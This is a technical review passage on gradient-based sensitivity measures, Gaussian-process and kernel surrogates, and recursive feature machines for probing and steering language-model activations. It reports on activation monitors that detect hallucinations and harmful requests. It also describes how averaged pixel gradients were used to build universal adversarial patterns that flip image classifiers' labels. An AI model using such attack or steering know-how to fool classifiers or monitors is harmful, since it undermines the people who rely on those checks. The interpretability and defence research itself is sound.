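If a neural network's weights are available, backpropagation can compute its exact gradients with a few times the computation of one forward pass. One can then average the squared gradients over a sample of inputs without fitting a surrogate, which is the main objection to using a GP surrogate on a network.

### Cost and error of direct averaging

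Draw $N$ inputs from the input distribution and compute the gradient of the output at each. The average squared slopes estimate the DGSMs, and the average outer product estimates the gradient matrix. The only error comes from the finite sample. Writing $g_i$ for the slope along input $i$, the relative standard error of the estimated DGSM is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_i - 1}{N}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g_i^4]}{\mathbb{E}[g_i^2]^2}.$$

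If the slope has the same size everywhere, $\kappa_i$ is 1 and a single gradient is enough. If the slope is normally distributed around zero, $\kappa_i$ is 3, and 1,000 gradients give a standard error of 4.5%. Narrow steep regions require more gradients. In the earlier example, where the output climbs from 0 to 1 within a thousandth of the input's range, $\kappa_i$ is 1,000, and reducing the error to 10% takes about 100,000 gradients. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, and the same gradients can be used for all of them.

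A GP works much worse with many inputs. Suppose the input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each uniform between 0 and 1, and all length-scales are equal. Under the squared exponential kernel, the outputs at two random images typically have a correlation of even 0.5 only if the length-scale is 9.7 times a pixel's whole range. With a length-scale that long, the GP prior makes the output almost linear in each pixel. With much shorter length-scales, nearly every image is too far from all the runs for them to inform the GP's prediction.

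Even choosing where to run the network can take longer than computing gradients. Choosing one point by information gain took Belakaria and colleagues at least nine seconds. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) reports about 0.03 seconds per image for a gradient of the image classifier ResNet-50. At that speed, nine seconds is enough for about 290 exact gradients, although the hardware probably differed.

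Finding important directions doesn't take many gradients either. In *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, Ji, Ren and Law (2019) set the number of gradients to $M = \alpha\beta\ln d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, $\alpha$ is a safety factor between 2 and 10, and $\beta$ should be greater than $k + 1$ when looking for $k$ directions. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 10, they needed 667 gradients for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

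Ji and colleagues added random noise to single images and found that one direction captured most of the change in the network's score at moderate noise levels, and two did at a higher level. A quadratic curve along the first direction gave the same mean and spread of the score as 50,000 direct runs. They estimated that this reduces computing time by two orders of magnitude, assuming that a gradient takes no longer than a run. If a gradient takes as long as five runs, the reduction is a factor of 15.

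Direct averaging can require many backward passes and a lot of memory. Each backward pass gives the slopes of one output, so a classifier with 1,000 labels needs 1,000 passes per image to get the slopes of every label's score. A GP can reuse the same runs for all outputs. The gradient matrix at a layer with 16,384 neurons has 268 million entries, so one would usually store only its diagonal or its leading eigenvectors.

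### What averaged gradients have shown

Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, ranked the inputs of a network by the square root of the DGSM, averaged over the training data and rescaled so that the scores add up to 100. They first trained a small network on 8,500 points from

$$y = \cos x_1 + \sin x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 + 0.01x_5$$

with independent standard normal inputs and a little noise. The network's scores put $x_3$ at twice $x_4$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ about level, and $x_5$ near zero. The exact function gives nearly the same picture:

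| Input | Score from exact slopes | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 15 | 3.5% |
| $x_2$ | 17 | 7.7% |
| $x_3$ | 45 | 71% |
| $x_4$ | 23 | 18% |
| $x_5$ | 0.2 | 0.002% |

So the network had learned the slopes well. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ have similar scores even though $x_2$ explains more than twice as much variance. Exact gradients remove the error in estimating a DGSM, but a DGSM still does not measure how much variance an input explains.

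The second test used a network that predicts credit card defaults from 23 features. Computing the scores for 25,000 customers took half a second. LIME, which fits a separate linear surrogate around each prediction, took six hours and picked the same top three features. A single GP fitted over the whole input range would not need 25,000 fits, so the comparison overstates how slow a surrogate has to be. Horel and colleagues then trained a smaller network on the roughly ten features that made up 90% of the total score. Its test error was 18.5%, compared with 18.7% for the original.

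The off-diagonal entries of the gradient matrix can contribute to a score too. A Shapley value divides a total among participants by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could join. Computing it usually means evaluating every subset of inputs, and there are $2^d$ of them. Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, avoid this by defining the importance of a set of inputs as the sum of its diagonal entries in $C$ plus the absolute value of the off-diagonal entry for each pair. The Shapley value then splits each pair's entry equally:

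$$\phi_i = C_{ii} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i}|C_{ij}|.$$

$C_{ij}$ is the average product of two first derivatives, so the score should not be read as a measure of interaction. Duan and Ökten write that the score includes interactions through mixed partial derivatives, but $C_{ij}$ contains none. $C_{12}$ is 1 for $f = x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction, and 0 for $f = x_1x_2$ with independent inputs centred on zero, where the only effect is interaction. The score is higher for inputs whose slopes tend to rise and fall together or in opposition.

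Sensitivity measures can be computed for hidden layers by using the activations in place of the inputs. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computed the gradient matrix of the loss, the error that training minimises, at several layers of the image classifier VGG-19. It defined the number of "active neurons" as the number of leading eigenvectors whose eigenvalues make up 95% of the total, though each eigenvector can combine many neurons.

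| Layer | Neurons | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,192 | 105 |
| 5 | 16,384 | 84 |
| 6 | 16,384 | 54 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 36 |

These counts are somewhat too low for a 95% threshold. The formula compares the square root of the share with 0.95, so the counts cover only about 90% of the total. Elsewhere in the paper, 50 directions at layer 7 leave 6% uncovered, so covering 95% must take more than 50, though the number needed is still a tiny fraction of 16,384.

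Cui and colleagues kept 50 directions at layer 7, discarded the rest, and replaced all later layers with a quadratic polynomial in the 50 they kept. The discarded directions had little effect on accuracy, which fell by 0.63 percentage points before retraining and recovered fully afterwards.

The same method worked less well on ResNet-110, where the eigenvalues fell more slowly. With 50 directions, the best accuracy after retraining was 90.5%, down from 93.8%. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because each layer of a ResNet adds its output to its input, which passes every direction on to the next layer. Transformers also do this, through the residual stream, so the low counts for VGG-19 may not hold for language models.

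Using the loss as the output also affects which directions appear important. The gradient of the loss is close to zero for images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, so the matrix mostly reflects images that it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. To learn what drives a particular label's score, one would average the gradients of that score instead.

Cui and colleagues also computed the gradient matrix with respect to the pixels and used it to build universal attacks, which are single patterns that change the predicted label of most images when added to them. They stepped along the leading eigenvector and, because the loss is nonlinear, recomputed the eigenvector after each step, using only the images whose labels had not yet changed. On new images, the final pattern changed 75% of VGG-19's labels, compared with 60% for an earlier method, which they limited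 to ten iterations, and 17% for a random pattern of the same size. Averaged slopes can thus identify directions that also matter for larger changes to the input, at least if one updates the slopes along the way.

### Layer weights and the gradient matrix

A layer's weights may already contain some of this information. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, a unit vector $v$ comes out with squared length $v^{\top}W^{\top}Wv$. The matrix $W^{\top}W$ therefore describes how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), which Radhakrishnan and co-authors published in its final form in 2024, proposed that training reweights features in proportion to their influence on the predictions. In symbols,

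$$W^{\top}W \propto C^{s},$$

where $C$ is the gradient matrix with respect to $h$ and $s$ is a positive power. Researchers call this the Neural Feature Ansatz. It has empirical support in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers.

Part of the alignment follows from the chain rule alone. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $W^{\top}$ times the gradient with respect to $Wh$, so $C = W^{\top}BW$, where $B$ is the gradient matrix at the layer's output. Any direction that $W$ maps to zero has a DGSM of zero, even in an untrained network. The ansatz also requires that $B$ not change the order of the remaining directions.

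The power $s$ depends on depth. If each of a network's $L$ linear layers multiplies a certain direction by $a$, the slope of the output along that direction is $a^L$. The direction's DGSM is then $a^{2L}$ and its entry in $W^{\top}W$ is $a^2$, so $s = 1/L$. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved this in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* for deep linear networks that start with balanced weights, meaning in effect that neighbouring layers are equally strong. Differences in sensitivity are therefore hard to see in the weights of a deep network. With ten layers, a direction whose DGSM is 1,000 times larger than another's has an entry only about twice as large.

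If the weights start out unbalanced, the relation still emerges during training as long as the training uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But Tansley and colleagues give examples of nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily well and do not satisfy the ansatz.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a relation that has to hold once training has converged. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and $n$ training examples, the pull of the loss $\ell$ and the pull of weight decay then cancel:

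$$\lambda W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\nabla_{Wh}\,\ell_i\right)h_i^{\top} = 0.$$

Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ from the left and applying the chain rule gives

$$W^{\top}W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\nabla_h\,\ell_i\right)h_i^{\top}.$$

In networks with five hidden layers trained on images, the right side of this equation generally correlated more closely with $W^{\top}W$ at convergence than the gradient matrix did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed training problems where the ansatz's prediction is nearly uncorrelated with the actual weights but the new relation still holds.

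The new relation contains the activations $h_i$ as well as the slopes, so a layer's weights reflect where the training data lie as well as what the output responds to. $W^{\top}W$ is therefore an unreliable substitute for the gradient matrix. Exact gradients also take so little computation that there is little reason to use a substitute.

The gradient matrix itself can mostly reflect the data, however. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study classifiers whose gradient at each training example points along the example itself. They prove that, under a limit on the size of the gradients and offsets, such classifiers minimise the training loss when the data are sparse, which roughly means that the network can fit each example independently of the others. If the gradient of an output at example $x_i$ is $c_i x_i$, the gradient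 matrix over the training set becomes

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i^2\,x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

When the $c_i$ are similar in size, the leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the training examples are largest, and one could find them without the network. In Walker and colleagues' experiments, the leading eigenvectors of real networks aligned with these directions to varying degrees. The alignment was weaker with more data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) and stronger in larger networks. It therefore makes sense to average gradients over held-out inputs as well and check whether the ranking changes.

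The theory of the gradient matrix is most complete for linear models. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model that repeatedly reweights its inputs by its own gradient matrix. It proves that, with unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the model finds the relevant subspace in the first update.

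### Rankings from outputs alone

Estimating Sobol indices requires only running the network, and most networks run quickly, so a small network may not need a surrogate. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, computed the indices of a network that predicts diabetes from eight inputs, using samples of up to 65,536 points. Glucose, body mass index and age were the most influential inputs. A network retrained on the top four inputs was about 80% accurate, compared with 82.5% for all eight and 69% for the other four. They consider the method practically impossible for larger image networks, which have thousands of pixels as inputs.

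Fel and colleagues had already avoided this problem in 2021 by using regions of the image as inputs. They divided each image into an 11 by 11 grid and gave each cell a mask value between 0 and 1, which fades the cell towards a plain colour. The 121 mask values are the inputs, and the score for a label is the output. With $N = 32$, estimating all the total Sobol indices takes 3,936 runs. This took 6.4 seconds per image on ResNet-50, about 200 times as long as computing a gradient.

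To test the rankings, Fel and colleagues deleted the most important pixels first and measured how quickly the network's score for the label fell, with lower results being better. On one version of ResNet-50, the result was 0.121 for Sobol indices, 0.174 for the gradient at the original image, and 0.123 for integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The plain gradient misses what happens when a region disappears altogether, but averaging gradients over larger changes closed almost all of the gap with Sobol indices.

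DGSMs would be easy to compute here. The mask values are independent and uniform, as the bound on the total Sobol index requires, and one backward pass gives the slopes along all 121 of them. None of the methods compared averages squared slopes over the masks, so the comparison does not show whether DGSMs would give equally good rankings.

Sobol indices did less well on text. A word cannot be partly masked, so the masks removed whole words, about half of them at a time. In the equivalent test on a film review classifier, where lower is again better, Sobol indices scored 0.662 and removing one word at a time scored 0.531. When the masks removed far fewer words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527. The input distribution, here the share of words removed, therefore affected the score much more than the choice between the two methods.

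For language models that write whole answers, the output varies even when the prompt stays the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare distributions of answers. For each token in a prompt, their method works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace the token with one of its nearest neighbours, a token with a similar vector in some embedding model, and sample answers again.
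3. Convert all the answers to vectors, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
4. Compute the energy distance between the two sets, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets minus the average distance within each set.
5. Test whether this distance is larger than chance would produce, then average the results over several neighbours.

The method doesn't use weights or gradients, but it requires many answers: 5,020 for a prompt of 50 tokens with five neighbours per token and 20 answers per version of the prompt. It describes only one prompt, so it is a local analysis even though it accounts for randomness in the output. Rauba and colleagues note that some tokens have closer neighbours than others, so the size of the change varies from token to token.

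The rankings differed widely between the seven language models, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44 and only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rauba and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models respond to different tokens, but noise could also explain it. In their medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and the order of words with no detectable effect will be random even if two models behave alike. Before comparing rankings between models, one would need to know how closely a single model's rankings agree when the same test is repeated.

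### Where a surrogate could still help

A surrogate could still be useful when exact gradients are unavailable, each evaluation is slow or expensive, and there are only a few variables.

A GP surrogate is most clearly useful when users can reach a model only through an interface that takes and returns text. Without the weights or a surrogate, one would have to estimate derivatives by perturbing every variable at many points, whereas a GP shares information between all the evaluations. With ten or fewer numerical variables, such as the sampling temperature or the proportion of examples of a certain kind in the prompt, a few dozen evaluations might be enough. Individual tokens are less suitable as variables because a GP would need a meaningful distance between them.

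Long sampled answers and human ratings are a less obvious case. The quantity of interest might be the average rating $R$ that people give to a model's answers. Nobody can backpropagate through a human rater, but if the weights are available, this isn't necessary. If the model gives answer $y$ to input $x$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\right].$$

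One can estimate the gradient of the expected rating by sampling an answer, having someone rate it, and multiplying the rating by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which backpropagation computes. The estimate is correct on average but often very noisy, especially for long answers.

The noise also biases DGSMs, because squaring a noisy slope estimate adds the variance of the noise. If the true slope is 0.1 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, the squared estimate averages 0.10 instead of 0.01. Multiplying two independent estimates of the slope removes this bias but not the noise. A GP models the observation noise and combines ratings from neighbouring points, so it may need fewer ratings when there are only a few variables. It would still need many, because the proportion of 50 sampled answers that have some property can have a standard error of up to 0.07, far more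 than a deterministic simulator's.

Some systems contain steps that have no useful derivative, such as running code, searching a database or picking the option with the highest score, so their output changes in jumps. The formula above still works if the system chooses at random with known probabilities. If the choice is deterministic, a GP would fit a smooth curve through the jumps. The curve's slopes could show the broad trend, but the bound on the total Sobol index doesn't hold for functions with jumps.

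Finally, a GP could provide better error bars when there are few runs. Direct averaging bases its error bars on how much the squared gradients vary, which is good enough with thousands of gradients. With only 20, the standard error for a normally distributed slope is 32%, and is itself poorly estimated. A GP can use smoothness to fill in the slopes between runs, and it can take the exact gradients as data. With five variables, 20 runs with gradients provide 120 observations, few enough for exact calculations. The GP would then supplement backpropagation, not replace it, and its error bars would be only as reliable as its kernel.

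## Kernel surrogates fitted to networks and their activations

Two lines of work have fitted kernel surrogates to neural networks. One learns GP kernels from the predictions of many similar networks. The other fits kernel regressions to the activations of a single language model and computes a gradient matrix from the fitted regressions. Neither uses a GP to compute DGSMs of a trained network, nor do the studies in the previous sections.

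### Kernels learned from families of networks

Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, wanted to describe the kind of function that a given network design tends to learn. Theorists had already shown that some very wide networks with random weights behave like draws from a GP, with a kernel that follows from the architecture. Li and colleagues estimated the kernel from ordinary finite networks instead:

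1. Train many networks that share an architecture and training procedure but start from different random weights.
2. Record their predictions on a set of inputs.
3. Find the kernel parameters that make all these predictions most probable under a GP.

They first tested whether the fitted kernel would show a known bias of neural networks, which learn low frequencies before high ones. They trained 20 networks on sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, and fitted a kernel that is also a sum of waves. The kernel contained only low frequencies early in training, but both low and high frequencies later.

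This bias affects DGSMs because the average squared slope of a wave grows with the square of its frequency. Suppose the ten waves have equal heights and a network has learned only the five slowest. Its output has half the variance of the target but 14% of the target's DGSM. A DGSM computed partway through training can therefore be far below its final value, even if the network already predicts fairly well.

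A second test used untrained networks with 16 to 512 layers. In the deepest ones, the fitted covariance dropped sharply with distance because the outputs varied so quickly. This began at 256 layers for networks with ReLU activations and at 512 layers for those with sine activations.

Li and colleagues also used the surrogate to find influential training points. For a GP without noise, the prediction at point $i$ from all the other points has mean and variance

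$$\mu_i = y_i - \frac{[K^{-1}Y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}},$$

so one matrix inverse gives the result of leaving out each point in turn. In the earlier example with two runs and a squared exponential kernel, the formula predicts 0.61 for the first run, which returned 0, and 0 for the second, which returned 1. Both predictions have the same variance, so the second run is the more surprising one and counts as more influential. Doing the same for a network would mean retraining it once for every point. Li and colleagues did retrain networks to check, and the GP's predictions were consistent with theirs at the influential points they compared. The GP overestimated the influence of points at the edge of the range.

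Their last application comes closest to ranking inputs. On tabular data with several features, they fitted one GP to the training data and another to the networks' predictions on held-out data, each with a separate length-scale for every feature. They then correlated the two sets of length-scales. Networks with a higher correlation tended to have a smaller gap between test and training error, with coefficients for this relation ranging from −0.53 to −0.86 across architectures and training lengths. In a larger comparison of 32 network configurations, the relation held for five of seven datasets.

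Li and colleagues call a feature unimportant if its length-scale exceeds the feature's range, but they use length-scales to predict how well networks generalise, not to rank features. As the ripple example showed, length-scales would give a poor ranking because they ignore how much the output changes. Li and colleagues already had a kernel and a set of predictions, so they could have obtained DGSMs by differentiating the posterior mean. Their networks were small enough for exact gradients, so they could easily have tested whether a GP ranks a network's inputs correctly.

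### How a recursive feature machine works

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, do compute a gradient matrix from a kernel surrogate. Their aim is to find a direction in a language model's activation space for a concept, such as harmful content or Shakespearean English. They use a recursive feature machine (RFM), which Radhakrishnan and co-authors introduced in the same work as the Neural Feature Ansatz. At each layer, the procedure is as follows:

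1. Label a set of prompts 1 if they contain the concept and 0 if they do not. Run the model on them and record the activation at the last token.
2. Fit a function that predicts the label from the activation, using kernel ridge regression.
3. Compute the gradient of this function at every training activation, and average the outer products to get a matrix $M$.
4. Put $M$ into the kernel and fit the function again. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a few rounds.
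5. Take the leading eigenvector of the final matrix as the concept's direction. An eigenvector has no natural sign, so choose the one for which activations with the concept score higher.

The kernel in step 2 is

$$k_M(x, x') = e^{-r_M/L}, \qquad r_M^2 = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,(x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j),$$

where $L$ is a bandwidth and $M$ is the identity matrix in the first round. Along an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, the length-scale is $L/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. A direction with four times the average squared slope of another therefore gets half its length-scale in the next round, which lets the new function change faster along it. An RFM thus takes its length-scales from the gradient matrix, not from the probability of the data.

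If the fitted function were linear, $f(h) = w^{\top}h$, its gradient would be $w$ everywhere and the gradient matrix would be $ww^{\top}$. The leading eigenvector would then be $w$ scaled to length 1, the direction given by a linear probe (a probe is any simple model that predicts a concept from activations). An RFM is more flexible because its function can be nonlinear and because the other eigenvectors can reveal concepts that depend on several directions.

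Theory provides little guarantee of how accurate these directions are. For the linear version with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, Cheng and colleagues prove that errors do not build up over the rounds, even though every round uses the same data, and that the error in the feature matrix shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions. An activation in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. With 400 prompts, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 3.2, so the guarantee would be of little use even if activations met its assumptions.

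### Why the fitted function is a GP mean

Kernel ridge regression looks for the function that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)^2 + \lambda\|f\|_k^2,$$

where the norm $\|f\|_k$ is large for functions that vary in ways the kernel makes unlikely. The solution is always a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data points, $f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j k(x, x_j)$. Substituting this sum turns the problem into minimising

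$$\|Y - K\alpha\|^2 + \lambda\,\alpha^{\top}K\alpha.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives $\alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}Y$, and hence

$$f(x_*) = k_*^{\top}\left(K + \lambda I\right)^{-1}Y.$$

This is the posterior mean of a GP with prior mean zero, with $\lambda$ in place of the noise variance $\eta^2$. The two functions are identical if the kernels match and $\lambda = \eta^2$. If the GP's kernel has a prior variance $\sigma_f^2$ and the ridge regression's kernel does not, the matching penalty is $\lambda = \eta^2/\sigma_f^2$.

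An RFM therefore computes a plug-in estimate of a gradient matrix for the function that maps activations to concept labels, averaged over the training activations.

A GP can normally put error bars on such an estimate, but this one cannot because $k_M$ is a form of the Laplace kernel, under which the gradient has no posterior.

Even the fitted function has no gradient at the training points, where an RFM needs it, because the kernel's sharp peak puts a kink at each one. Leaving out the kernel centred on a point gives a usable gradient there. For the two runs in the earlier example, the curve fitted with the Laplace kernel has a slope of 1.31 to the left of $x = 1$ and −1 to the right, and leaving out that point's own kernel gives their average, 0.16. The mean squared slope at the two runs is then 0.10, compared with 1.02 over the interval between them. The omission distorts the directions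 less than the size of the slopes. In the first round the peak is equally steep on all sides, so including it would add the same amount to the squared slope in every direction and leave the eigenvectors unchanged.

With a smoother kernel, such as the squared exponential or Matérn-5/2, the formulas for the full posterior would apply. With 400 labels and equal length-scales, the fitted function's gradients at the training activations all lie in the span of the differences between those activations, which covers at most 399 of the 4,096 dimensions. In the remaining 3,697 or more directions, the plug-in DGSM is exactly zero, which would normally mean that they have no effect. The full posterior would instead give them their prior slope variance, because the data contain no information about them.

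### Monitoring and steering results

To monitor a model, Beaglehole and colleagues project new activations onto the directions and predict whether the concept is present, using either one layer or all layers combined. To steer the model, they add a multiple of each layer's direction to that layer's activations while the model generates its answer.

The monitoring tests on Llama-3.1-8B use four benchmarks. Three involve detecting whether a text contains a hallucination, meaning a made-up claim. The fourth, HaluEval-Wild, involves classifying texts into six types of risky query. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

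| Method | HaluEval | HaluEval (general) | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 | 67.9 |
| RFM, all layers | 93.8 | 83.7 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 84.0 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o reading the text | 65.2 | 65.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

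On most of these benchmarks, probing the activations of a small model worked much better than asking a larger one, and the choice of probe mattered less. Results on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild varied by three to nine percentage points between random splits of the data, so small differences between probes there are not meaningful. At a single layer, the RFM's clearest advantage was on the general version of HaluEval, where the directions came from a different task, question answering. Results for other concepts were also mixed. For harmful requests to Llama-3.3-70B, the best-layer RFM had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.85, against 0.67 for linear regression. For toxic messages, linear regression scored 0.73 and the RFM 0.69.

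In the steering tests, Beaglehole and colleagues got models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript by adding the JavaScript directions. GPT-4o rated the translations, and those produced with RFM directions had the highest average rating. The researchers checked 15 top-rated programs by hand, and 14 ran and passed at least five test cases. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well. Another direction, learned from product reviews with one to five stars, could gradually move the model's own reviews from very negative to very positive.

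A later version of the work appeared in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), it covered 512 concepts, and finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one GPU and fewer than 500 training samples. The team could not test closed models such as Claude because the method needs access to activations.

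Two further papers from 2026 compare RFMs with simpler methods. Radhakrishnan co-wrote both, so neither is an independent test. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used the same 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B. They activated a concept by putting an instruction before the prompt, for example to play someone who is afraid of marriage. They asked the steered model five questions per concept, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept. The table gives average success rates in per cent. The mean difference is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and principal component analysis finds the main direction in the differences between pairs of activations.

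| Method | Fixed token | Token chosen by attention | Same, with graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3 | 78.2 | 94.8 |
| Mean difference | 42.1 | 74.4 | – |
| Principal component analysis | 40.9 | 73.8 | – |
| Logistic regression | 44.6 | 69.7 | – |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 50.8 | 83.5 |

The RFM came first in every column, but it led the mean difference by only four to seven points. The choice of token mattered far more. In the first column, the activations come from the same token near the end of the prompt at every layer, as in the earlier work. In the second, each layer uses whichever of the last four tokens attends most to the instruction, which improved the RFM's result by 29 points. In the third, the amount of attention to the instruction also replaces the label 1, so the surrogate predicts how active the concept is instead of whether the instruction was there. These graded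 labels did not always help, and with the original amount of data they lowered the RFM's average on Llama-3.1-70B from 83.0% to 72.5%.

These success rates are somewhat inflated, because Davarmanesh and colleagues tried several steering strengths and kept the best score for each question. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead chose one strength per task in advance and tested it on new prompts. Their 11 tasks included step-by-step reasoning, summarising and refusing unsafe requests. Averaged over four models, RFM directions scored 66%, mean differences 67% and logistic regression 68%. Each model's average comes from 550 prompts and has a standard error of about two points, so the methods are practically tied. When the strength could vary with the activation, RFM directions scored 79% and the other two methods 76%.

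### Readable and used directions

An RFM approximates the relation between activations and labels. The labels come from people or datasets, not from the network, so backpropagation through the network cannot provide the slopes of this relation, and a surrogate is useful even with full access to the weights. But the slopes only show which directions in activation space predict the concept, and the network's later layers may respond to quite different directions.

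A small example shows how a probe's gradient matrix can differ from the network's. Suppose a concept raises the first coordinate of the activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both coordinates also have noise with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept by itself, but it can be used to predict most of the noise in the first. The best linear probe therefore subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first. If half of the prompts contain the concept, this raises the accuracy from 69% to 87%. In the probe's gradient matrix, the second coordinate has 81% of the DGSM of the first. If the network's output depends only on the first coordinate, the network's exact gradient matrix gives the second a DGSM of zero.

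The mean difference avoids this problem because it points along the first coordinate only. This may be why it steered so much better than linear regression in the second column of the table above, even though linear regression was a good monitor in the earlier tests. Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that directions for detecting a concept work for steering at all. They point out that telling English from Chinese is trivial, and that there is no obvious reason why a direction that does so should make a model translate. They call the link between detection and steering an open question.

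*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering with mean differences had no effect for concepts that are present in a network's activations but do not line up with the directions its final layer converts into words. A score for this alignment had a correlation of 0.86 with how well steering worked across 13 families of concepts in a Qwen model, and 0.84 across 14 families in a Llama model, excluding families with very low scores.

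Hsu and colleagues found the opposite case, directions that steer a model well but work poorly as monitors. They fine-tuned models with LoRA and ReFT, which here learn a single direction per layer from examples of the desired output. On Qwen2.5-7B, both methods gave higher average steering accuracy than RFM directions with a fixed strength. But as monitors, their directions averaged only 71% and 69% accuracy across layers, barely better than the 66% for random directions, while RFM directions reached 96%.

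A steering test gives part of the evidence that a surrogate for labels lacks, because it changes the activation and measures what the network does. It needs a control, however. Hsu and colleagues repeated their tests with random directions, with these results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Direction | Strength | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.8 |
| Random | Fixed | 32.0 |
| RFM | Fixed | 65.1 |
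| Random | Varies with the activation | 72.4 |
| RFM | Varies with the activation | 86.5 |

With a fixed strength, RFM directions doubled the accuracy while random directions had no effect, which is good evidence that the network responds to the RFM directions in particular. With a variable strength, set by a trained vector at each layer, even random directions worked well. Much of that success comes from training the vectors, so a high score is weaker evidence about the direction itself.

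Successful steering also does not prove that the network normally relies on a direction. The added vector may push activations far outside their usual range, so the network could be responding to changes that never occur in ordinary use. To test for reliance, one can remove the activation's component along the direction and check whether the behaviour disappears. Steering does not rank directions either, since others might have a larger effect on the output. For small changes, exact gradients give that ranking directly.

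An RFM could become a surrogate for the network itself if it were fitted to the network's outputs instead of the labels. To collect these outputs, one would shift the activation at some layer, run the remaining layers, and record an output such as the score of a particular word. A GP with a smooth kernel, fitted to these outputs, would give DGSMs for directions along with their uncertainty, and one could check them against exact gradients. But a few hundred runs would leave most of the 4,096 directions unexplored, so one would first have to choose a small number of them.

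## Choosing the variables, their range and their number in a network

Researchers have to choose the inputs, their ranges and an output before they can use a GP to rank variables in a network, and each choice can change the ranking.

### What can serve as an input

The table lists the main candidates. An embedding is the vector that the network looks up for a token.

| Candidate | What a slope means | Can one set it independently? | Number |
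|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Change in a score per unit of brightness | Yes, but most settings look like noise | Thousands |
| Token | Nothing, because tokens are discrete | Yes, by replacing it | One per word or piece of a word |
| Embedding coordinate | Change in the output as the vector moves away from a real token | Yes, but the result is not a token | Hundreds or thousands per token |
| Residual-stream coordinate | Change per unit of one entry of the activation | Yes, but the entries vary together in real activations | Hundreds or thousands |
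| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Change per unit of the feature's direction | Only partly, because the directions overlap | More than the activation has coordinates |
| Steering strength | Change per unit of a chosen direction | Yes | As few as one likes |

For a token, one can only differentiate with respect to its embedding $e$. The gradient gives an estimate of about $(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla f$ for the change in output when a token with embedding $e'$ is swapped in. This estimate is accurate only if the output is nearly linear over the whole step. Averaging over many texts does not solve this, because the embeddings of real tokens are isolated points. As with the earlier input whose range had a gap, the DGSM does not bound the variance. Replacing tokens and measuring the change in the output is safer.

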